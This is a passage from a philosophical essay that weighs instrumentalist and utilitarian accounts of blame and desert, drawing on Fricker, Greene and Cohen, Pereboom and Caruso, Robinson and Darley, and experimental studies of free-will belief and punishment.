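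Another objection is that Klampfer explains when to *hold* people responsible but not when they *are* responsible. He answers with an example from the political philosopher David Miller. A teacher comes back from break to find her classroom in a mess. If she concludes that Johnny made it, she may be mistaken, because Katy may have made it. If she makes Johnny responsible for clearing it up, her decision may be unjustified, but it cannot be incorrect in the same way. Klampfer infers that we could go on assigning responsibility even if nobody were really responsible for anything. But the example also supports his critics, because Johnny's not having made the mess is a good reason for the teacher not to blame him, even though it is a poor reason for him to refuse to help tidy up.

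The last objection is that good effects are the wrong kind of reason for blame. Klampfer illustrates it with a demon who will punish you unless you admire a saucer of mud, a case like the pedestrian's £1,000 bribe. He argues that philosophers have found no satisfactory general way to separate the right kinds of reason from the wrong ones, so critics cannot simply assume that the effects of blame are the wrong kind, as the demon's threat is. He adds that sincere blame involves believing that someone did wrong through a fault they could correct, so he thinks his theory does not recommend blaming innocent people.

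However, a sincere belief can be false. Suppose the teacher sincerely believes that Johnny made the mess, and her blame makes him tidier. By Klampfer's definition, Johnny is then responsible for a mess that Katy made. Klampfer could add that people are responsible only for what they have done. This would solve the problem, but the usefulness of blaming Johnny doesn't explain why we should add this condition.

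### Fricker on shared understanding

In *What's the Point of Blame* (2016), Miranda Fricker describes the benefit of blame more specifically, and argues that its point is to bring the blamer's and the wrongdoer's moral understandings closer together. Her central case is "communicative blame", in which one person tells another that they are at fault to make them see, with remorse, what they have done.

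*Minimalist Blame* (Fricker, 2025) illustrates this with a scene from Jane Austen's *Emma*. At a picnic, Emma makes a cruel joke about Miss Bates, a poor woman who has known her since she was a baby. Mr Knightley asks how she could be so unfeeling. Emma tries to laugh it off and says Miss Bates probably didn't understand. He tells her that Miss Bates understood perfectly. He concedes that Miss Bates can be ridiculous, but says this would excuse the joke only if Miss Bates were rich or Emma's equal.

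Fricker thinks the exchange matters because people who have suffered a wrong can misjudge how serious it was, so each side must be open to the other's view. She also thinks practices of blame are worth keeping only if they tend to produce mutual understanding, and that we should outgrow vengeful blame that does not even aim at this.

Fricker argues that communicative blame does not harm the wrongdoer, because seeing the truth about your own conduct cannot be a harm, however much it hurts. She concludes that such blame needs no justification from basic desert. A pure utilitarian can accept that conclusion but must count the pain of blame as a harm. The pain of Emma's remorse counts against Mr Knightley's reproach, as any other pain would. His reproach is still justified if it leads her to treat Miss Bates and others better, and if nothing gentler would have done as well.

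Bringing people into agreement is also not always good. If a woman's relatives blame her for marrying outside their religion, they may persuade her to feel remorse, and everyone will then share a mistaken view. Eugene Chislenko objects that Fricker infers from one useful function of blame that the practice is good overall. He compares blame with revenge, which may also do some good, for example by deterring attacks, but few would conclude that revenge is a good practice.

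Jefferson (2026), in *Working out how blame works*, is similarly cautious, although she rejects Queloz's argument that the effects of blame cannot justify it. She thinks that an account of what blame does could in principle support an instrumentalist justification, but that no existing account is developed enough to do so. An explanation of why people blame each other may also make blame look bad.

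### Does blame make people better?

Instrumentalist theories depend on blame improving people, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, Brink and Nelkin cite research suggesting that children more readily accept norms as their own when adults do not rely on external rewards and punishments. Some of this research also suggests that blaming children is unproductive, and some parents and teachers now try to set an example instead.

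Brink and Nelkin cite two works by Kohn, from 1993 and 2006, without giving figures. They do not claim that this settles the matter, and they warn that some of the claims may confuse blame with punishment. Taking away Jane's computer games is a punishment, while telling her that kicking was wrong and asking how Jimmy feels is closer to what Fricker has in mind. A study could show that punishments fail without showing whether reproaches do. Brink and Nelkin are arguing against defining blame by its function, so they need only show that blame could be counterproductive. If we discovered that blame never produced remorse, they say, we would not conclude that we had never blamed anyone.

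Moody and Nojoumian (2025), in *Blame: What is it good for?*, make the stronger claim that blaming children does not have the effects instrumentalists hope for. If they are right, this is a serious problem for Jefferson, because childhood is when moral agency has the most room to develop. Blaming adults might still be useful, since an adult may already understand the reasons and only need reminding of them.

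Philosophers also disagree about the effects of blaming adults. Wang (2025), in *What Is Counterproductive about Angry Blame?*, describes a debate in which some think angry blame has great practical value, while others think it does so much harm that we should abandon it or change it drastically. The effect of blame may also depend on who does the blaming. In five studies with 1,316 participants, Ghezae, Yang and Yu (2025), in *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, found that people think blame is less effective when it comes from someone with low moral standing. This fits Jefferson's point about people who ignore critics they don't respect, but the studies measured people's expectations about blame rather than its actual effects.

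Deterrence research doesn't fill this gap, because it mostly measures conduct. The Queensland drivers who sped less after a heavier penalty may not have cared any more about other people's safety than before.

Instrumentalists can reply that a practice of blame may work even if most single acts of blame fail. Suppose the people in a town reproach each other 100 times a year. Each reproach does 5 units of harm and prevents only 3 by changing the person who receives it, for a direct net loss of 200 units. But because people grow up expecting to answer for what they do, 50 wrongs that would each have done 20 units of harm never happen. That prevents 1,000 units of harm, so the practice has a net gain of 800. Researchers who followed only the people who were reproached would conclude that blame did more harm than good.

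This shows that the reply is coherent but doesn't establish that it is true. The town might also do better with a different practice. Suppose people calmly explained to wrongdoers why their conduct was wrong, and each explanation did 1 unit of harm and prevented 3. If people committed 40 fewer wrongs because they expected to have to listen to such explanations, the net gain would be 100 × 2 + 40 × 20 = 1,000 units, or 200 more than with blame.

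Cabantangan describes several versions of this objection to Vargas. Kelly McCormick points out that if another system could also build better beings, we would not need the one we have. Derk Pereboom argues that we would do better to consider effects in each case. Vargas replies that we needn't adopt the most effective practice if changing would be too burdensome, for example because human psychology makes the new one hard to learn. In the town, a one-time loss of 600 units would be worth accepting, since the town would make it up in only three years. But if people could never learn to explain calmly, and trying made everyone miserable every year, the town should keep using reproach.

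Cabantangan's own solution treats praise and blame as a game in the sense defined by the philosopher Bernard Suits. Players of a game accept rules that forbid the most efficient way of reaching their goal, such as the rule that golfers may not carry the ball to the hole. A practice of blame would then be no more objectionable for being inefficient than golf is. This is unlikely to persuade a utilitarian, because most people do not choose to be blamed, whereas golfers choose to play.

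Better evidence would have to come from comparing whole practices. Researchers could, for example, train teachers at randomly chosen schools to explain and set an example without blaming, then compare those schools with others over several years. To measure moral agency as well as obedience, they would need to observe how children treated each other when they thought no adult was watching. If children in the schools without blame behaved at least as well and were no less happy, an instrumentalist would have reason to want other schools to stop blaming children too. Jefferson accepts the general point that we should give up our present ways of blaming people, where we can, if they don't make people more sensitive to moral reasons.

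## Should we stop believing in desert? The case for reform and the case for caution

Pure utilitarians give desert no weight of its own, but most people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Whether utilitarians should try to change that belief depends on its effects, which can be good even if the belief is false. Reformers think that belief in desert makes people cruel and stops them looking for the causes of crime. More cautious writers fear that people who lost the belief would respect the law less, or that governments would treat offenders worse in the name of public safety.

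### Mr Puppet

Courts officially ask whether a defendant was generally capable of acting rationally, not whether he had libertarian free will, and neuroscience is unlikely to show that most people lack this capacity. Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, accept this, but think that popular support for the law rests on a different idea. People want to know whether a crime was really the defendant's doing or only the result of his genes, his upbringing or his brain. Greene and Cohen think this question is confused, because there is no "him" apart from these causes who could have made the decision.

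Greene and Cohen imagine scientists who design a man, Mr Puppet, by selecting his genes and scripting every significant event in his life so that he will become a criminal. He murders someone during a drug deal. The lead scientist testifies that such plans have worked for 95 per cent of the people in the project. Mr Puppet is as rational as other murderers, so a court would hold him fully responsible, but to Greene and Cohen this seems unfair. They then ask how he differs from anybody else, since other people don't control their genes and upbringing either. The only difference is that nobody planned how other people would turn out.

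Greene and Cohen expect neuroscience to make this vivid to people who have no patience for philosophy. They imagine that you might one day watch a film of your own brain choosing between soup and salad, with the neurons for soup in red and those for salad in blue. They predict that jurors who grew up with such films would see no point in separating the truly guilty from the victims of "neuronal circumstances", and would support punishment only for its effects.

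They would keep most of what Bentham wanted from the courts, including deterrence, detention of dangerous people and the usual excuses. They don't expect anyone to stop feeling resentment in daily life. Space is curved, but we can treat it as flat in a grocery store and use the correct theory to launch a spacecraft. Similarly, they think we can go on resenting rude neighbours but should set desert aside when we write criminal laws or decide whether to execute someone.

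A compatibilist can argue that if Mr Puppet is as rational as the rest of us, and we are responsible for what we do, then perhaps he is responsible too, however strange his childhood was. Greene and Cohen reply that the more we learn about his life, the harder it is to see punishing him as worthwhile in itself. Many people may feel this way, but the reply is a psychological claim, and later experiments give some reason to doubt it.

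### Waller on unequal starts

In *Against Moral Responsibility* (2011), the philosopher Bruce Waller wants to drop desert from private life as well as from the law. He thinks it is unfair to blame one person and praise another for differences that ultimately result from luck, and like Sidgwick's determinist, he includes differences in effort. He argues that small early advantages, such as an encouraging parent, tend to grow rather than even out.

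He also thinks that blame discourages us from asking why people behave badly. For example, a nurse might give a patient the wrong drug because two bottles look alike. If the hospital blames her, other nurses may hide their mistakes, and the bottles will stay next to each other on the shelf. Suppose that without blame, nurses make 100 such mistakes a year and report 80, and the hospital can prevent half of the reported ones from happening again. There will be 60 the next year. With blame, nurses may take more care and make only 90 mistakes, but if they report only 20, the hospital will prevent 10 and there will still be 80.

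A pure utilitarian can use this argument more easily than the one about unfairness. But it works better for hospitals than for burglary, since burglars will not report their own crimes whatever we do about blame.

Waller thinks we can give up desert and still judge that an act was wrong and that the person who did it has a bad character. He also thinks people can take responsibility for something, such as a department's budget, in the sense of being in charge of it, without deserving to suffer if it goes badly. Sincere apology is still possible too, in his view. The careless driver can admit that she hit the pedestrian because of a fault of her own, be sorry about it and want to change, without believing that she deserves punishment.

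### Detention as quarantine

Anyone who gives up desert still has to decide what to do about violent people. Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso compare detaining them with quarantining someone who has a dangerous infection. The patient has done nothing wrong and doesn't deserve to lose their freedom, but we may isolate them to protect everyone else.

Pereboom and Caruso justify this by the right to defend ourselves and others, not by utility. That right allows only as much harm as protection requires, so we should not detain someone if supervision would be enough. We also have to treat detainees decently, try to make them less dangerous, and release them when the danger has passed. Caruso adds that governments prevent disease mainly through measures such as providing clean water, and should similarly prevent crime by dealing with its social causes, such as poverty and untreated mental illness.

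Pereboom and Caruso's view differs from utilitarianism in practice. Suppose a man has attacked two people and will be dangerous for another two years. He loses 50 units of well-being for each year he is detained. If the state held him for three further years as a warning to others, he would lose another 150 units, but this would prevent attacks that would do 200 units of harm. A utilitarian should hold him for the extra three years unless some milder warning would do better. For Pereboom and Caruso, those years would mostly be a way of using a man who no longer threatens anyone. Pereboom does accept some deterrent penalties, such as fines and short prison terms, but he tries to justify these by self-defence too.

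Their theory also implies, without relying on desert, that the sheriff who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot acts wrongly. The man threatens nobody, so no right of self-defence allows the sheriff to hang him.

Like Wootton's preventive system, the theory seems to let the state detain dangerous people who have never committed a crime. Pereboom and Caruso can answer that our predictions are too inaccurate to justify this. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 will commit a serious assault, and a test identifies 8 of them but wrongly identifies 5 per cent of the other 990. The state would then detain about 58 people, of whom about 50 were harmless. But with a perfect test, the theory would seem to allow detention before any crime, though in comfortable conditions and only if nothing milder worked.

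Another objection, from Saul Smilansky, is that if offenders deserve no hardship, we seem to owe them compensation for detaining them. He thinks prisons would have to become very pleasant, and he calls the result "funishment". This would be expensive and might attract people to crime. Pereboom and Caruso can reply that we owe people in quarantine decent conditions, not luxury, and that most people hate even comfortable confinement.

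Pereboom recommends that blame in ordinary life take the form of moral protest. The pedestrian can tell the driver that she was careless with his safety and ask her to explain herself. He does this to protect himself and others, help her improve, and perhaps repair relations between them. She can apologise, and he can stop holding the accident against her.

A reformer can reject the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and still accept some of the claims that victims make. Clarke repeats an example in which you deserve an apology from a neighbour who accidentally tore up your plants, even if you don't care about your garden. A reformer could similarly say that the pedestrian deserves an apology because he was the one who got hurt, without holding that the driver's discomfort in apologising is part of what anyone is owed.

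### Sadness in place of resentment

Many philosophers think we would lose something important if we protested without resentment. R. Jay Wallace argues that resentment and indignation show how much we care about morality, and that expressing them strengthens a community's commitment to its standards. Menges answers in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame* (2014) that sadness can do this too. If a friend repeats something you told her in confidence, you may be sad that she wronged you, and this shows that you care about loyalty.

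Wallace replied that sadness is less suited to this role. We can be sad about a broken clock, whereas resentment is about how one person has treated another. Menges therefore describes two more specific emotions, "self-wronged" and "other-wronged" sadness, as he calls them. Like resentment and indignation, each involves the thought that someone has wronged somebody. English has no ordinary words for them, but Menges points out that English speakers presumably felt schadenfreude before they borrowed the word from German.

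Someone might object that sadness doesn't condemn anyone. Menges distinguishes two meanings of "condemn". If it means judging that someone broke a moral rule, this kind of sadness includes that judgement. If it means wanting to teach the wrongdoer a lesson or make them feel bad, sadness doesn't condemn, but critics of blame object to this desire because it often makes people defiant. Counting the desire as a benefit of blame would therefore beg the question.

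Menges argues in detail only against Wallace, though he believes the point applies to other defences of blame. He concludes that whether we should try to give up blame is still open. A utilitarian would want to know which response has better effects, and the evidence on whether blame improves people is thin. Sadness also hurts the person who feels it, sometimes for longer than anger does. And if a driver takes more care because she fears other people's anger, their sadness may not worry her as much.

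### The usefulness of desert

The legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley made the best-known case for caution in *The Utility of Desert* (1997). They argue that criminal law should follow people's shared ideas of desert because this prevents more crime than trying to prevent crime directly.

1. Most people obey the law mainly because of their own moral beliefs and what their friends and families would think of them, not because they fear punishment.
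2. The law can influence these beliefs and opinions only if people trust it to condemn those who deserve it.
3. People lose this trust when courts punish someone they consider blameless, or give a sentence that they consider far too harsh or too lenient.
4. So a law that follows shared ideas of desert will win more compliance than one that departs from them to deter or detain people.

People know that murder is wrong without consulting a statute, so their trust in the law matters most when they are unsure whether something is wrong. Someone who doubts whether it is wrong to copy software may accept that it is because the law forbids it, if the law is usually right about other things.

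Robinson later called this "empirical desert", because it concerns what people think wrongdoers deserve, whatever the truth may be. A utilitarian can therefore accept the argument without believing in desert. Suppose a harsh new sentence deters 100 thefts a year in a city of 500,000, but most residents consider it outrageous. If one resident in 1,000 loses respect for the law and commits one theft a year as a result, this will add 500 thefts a year, and the sentence will do more harm than good.

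These numbers are invented, and the size of the real effect is uncertain. Janice Nadler (2005) found that people who had read about laws they considered unjust said they were more willing to break other laws, but such statements are weak evidence about crime. Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) ran their own studies and doubted that the law has to follow desert closely to keep people's respect.

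Robinson and Darley's argument also assumes that people sentence by desert. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) tested this in *Why Do We Punish?*. In one study, 336 participants read about crimes and recommended punishments. Their recommendations depended heavily on how serious the offence was and how morally bad it seemed. How likely such offenders were to be caught and how common the crime was had almost no effect, although both should matter for deterrence.

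In a further study of 351 participants, many strongly supported deterrence as a theory of punishment, but the sentences they chose still followed desert. Robinson and Darley can take this as evidence that the intuition about desert is deeply held. A reformer can answer that people already accept the aim of preventing crime and have not noticed that their sentences do little to achieve it.

Another reason for caution is that desert protects offenders. Suppose a man steals bicycles compulsively and nothing cures him. His thefts do 60 units of harm a year, and locking him up does 50, including his own suffering. If no less harmful way of stopping him exists, a utilitarian should detain him for as long as this remains true, perhaps for life. A retributivist would release him after a few months, because nobody deserves life in prison for stealing bicycles. *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes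 Towards Punishment* (2026) points out that retributive punishment must be proportionate to the wrong, while someone who cares only about consequences may support severe restrictions to prevent future harm. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* reports that the legal scholar Stephen Morse and the philosopher Adina Roskies also deny that abandoning desert leads to softer sentences.

Pereboom and Caruso can reject a life sentence for the bicycle thief because they appeal to self-defence, which does not justify doing great harm to prevent minor harm. This makes their version of reform safer than a purely utilitarian one.

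### Does doubting free will make people more lenient?

If Greene and Cohen are right, people will want less retribution when they come to doubt free will. Shariff, Greene and colleagues tested this in four studies in *Free Will and Punishment* (2014). In a survey of 244 Americans, those who believed more strongly in free will were more supportive of retribution, but no more supportive of punishment that aims to benefit society.

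In the most striking experiment, 46 students read one of two passages from a book by the scientist Francis Crick, either one that rejects free will or an unrelated one. They then recommended a prison sentence for a fictional man who had beaten someone to death. A two-year treatment would almost certainly stop him from reoffending, and both sides in court agreed that imprisoning him afterwards would deter nobody, so any further prison time would be purely retributive. Students who had read the argument against free will recommended an average of about five years in prison after the treatment, and the others about ten. These figures are rough because the students chose from seven options, and Shariff and colleagues averaged the options' ranks, not the years.

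A third study, with 88 students, used magazine-style articles about brain research that never mentioned free will. Students who read them recommended shorter sentences than students who read about nuclear power and headache remedies. They also rated the killer less blameworthy, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Finally, students on a ten-week neuroscience course recommended lighter sentences at the end than at the start. Geography students showed no significant change, but the difference between the two classes was far from significant, so it isn't clear that the neuroscience was responsible.

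Later researchers could not find the same effect in larger samples. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, recruited 1,080 people online and asked about half of them to rewrite statements against free will in their own words. These participants rated their agreement with "I have free will" at 67 out of 100 on average, compared with 83 for the others. Some participants then learned that one worker had stolen 80 cents from another, and either rated how much they blamed the thief or decided how much of the thief's pay to take away. Doubts about free will made no significant difference to blame or punishment. The two groups' punishments differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, while the difference in the experiment with Crick's passage was 0.82.

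In another experiment, Monroe and colleagues found that blame depended strongly on whether people thought the particular wrongdoer was able to choose. This is a problem for Greene and Cohen, who claim that ordinary blame rests on a belief in libertarian free will. If people mainly care whether someone could make a choice without coercion, jurors could watch films of brains making decisions and still think that most defendants deserve punishment.

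Legal training does not seem to make people more responsive to these arguments. Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues found in *Professional judges’ disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment* that judges who doubted free will did not punish less.

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) provide the most complete evidence in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, which combines the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. They measured effects in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

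| Outcome of arguing against free will | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
| Punishment (9 experiments) | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |
| Cheating (8 experiments) | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |

The arguments weakened belief in free will only slightly. On average, participants exposed to them punished less, as reformers hope, and cheated more, as their opponents fear, but either difference could be due to chance. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which often means that small studies that found no effect went unpublished. When Genschow, Cracco and colleagues corrected for this, both effects fell to zero, though they warn that the correction is unreliable with so few experiments.

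This is evidence against the idea that having people read passages from Crick would make a country more lenient. It is much weaker evidence about a society in which people grow up without believing in free will, because the experiments changed people's beliefs only slightly, and the change seemed to fade even within a single session.

Surveys can measure long-held beliefs. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, asked 8,917 people how much punishment someone deserves for minor wrongs, such as keeping too much change or denting a parked car and driving away. Within countries, people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger rated the deserved punishment 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and it doesn't show that the belief causes the harshness. People may believe in free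 will partly because they want to hold wrongdoers to account.

Some also fear that brain research will make courts harsher by making offenders look permanently dangerous. *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* notes that studies of psychopathic and schizophrenic offenders have found no evidence of this. In one study that Shariff and colleagues cite, judges gave a hypothetical psychopath a shorter sentence when they learned of a biological cause for his condition.

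### Encouraging a belief that utilitarians deny

As Walton and colleagues note, some writers have used the experiments on cheating to argue for protecting the public from the idea that free will is an illusion. Smilansky had already argued on philosophical grounds that society benefits from illusions about free will. A utilitarian who agreed might encourage other people to believe in desert without sharing the belief.

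Pure utilitarianism doesn't rule this out, since on that view a lie is wrong only because of its effects. Sidgwick accepted that it may be right to do some things in secret that it would be wrong to do openly. He added that this opinion should be kept "comparatively secret". Bernard Williams called such views "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because they suit an elite that manages everyone else's beliefs.

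A utilitarian should also consider the risk that the public will discover that officials are promoting a belief in desert they don't hold. Suppose a government campaign to strengthen that belief would prevent 100 units of harm a year by improving people's conduct, but would add 60 by making them more punitive, for a net gain of 40. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent each year, and the loss of trust would do 500 units of harm, the expected harm from discovery is 50, so the campaign does more harm than good. The true chance is probably much higher, because a national campaign involves many people, and utilitarians have been publishing their doubts about desert since the eighteenth century. And the campaign may barely improve people's conduct, in which case it would have no benefit to justify the risk.

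A legislature can follow people's belief in desert without encouraging it. It could say openly that it sets sentences partly by what most citizens consider deserved, because people cooperate more with a law they respect. Robinson and Darley's published argument doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. Believers in desert would still get the sentences they thought right, even if they disliked the legislature's reason.

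Publicity might still weaken the policy. Robinson and Darley want people to treat the law as a moral guide when they are unsure, and someone who learns that the law only reflects public opinion may trust it less. That person would still learn from the law what their neighbours are likely to condemn, and knowing this helps keep people law-abiding.

Public opinion about desert can also be terrible. If most people in a country believe that gay couples deserve prison, a law that follows their view may win respect, but it will also ruin lives. A utilitarian has to count that suffering and will often conclude that the law should depart from public opinion and accept some loss of respect. The law may then change what people think. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom Shariff and colleagues quote, compared the effect of a criminal sentence on public feeling to the effect of a seal on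 hot wax. If he was right, a legislature that follows people's belief in desert helps to keep that belief alive. A legislature that slowly moved away from it might make people's ideas of desert milder.

Honesty is harder for a utilitarian in private. Suppose a murdered man's mother asks the judge, after the trial, whether the killer deserved his sentence. The judge can truthfully say that the law sets this sentence for a very serious crime. But if she asks again, and a simple "yes" would comfort her for years without harming anyone, a pure act utilitarian should say "yes", even if he believes that nobody deserves to suffer.
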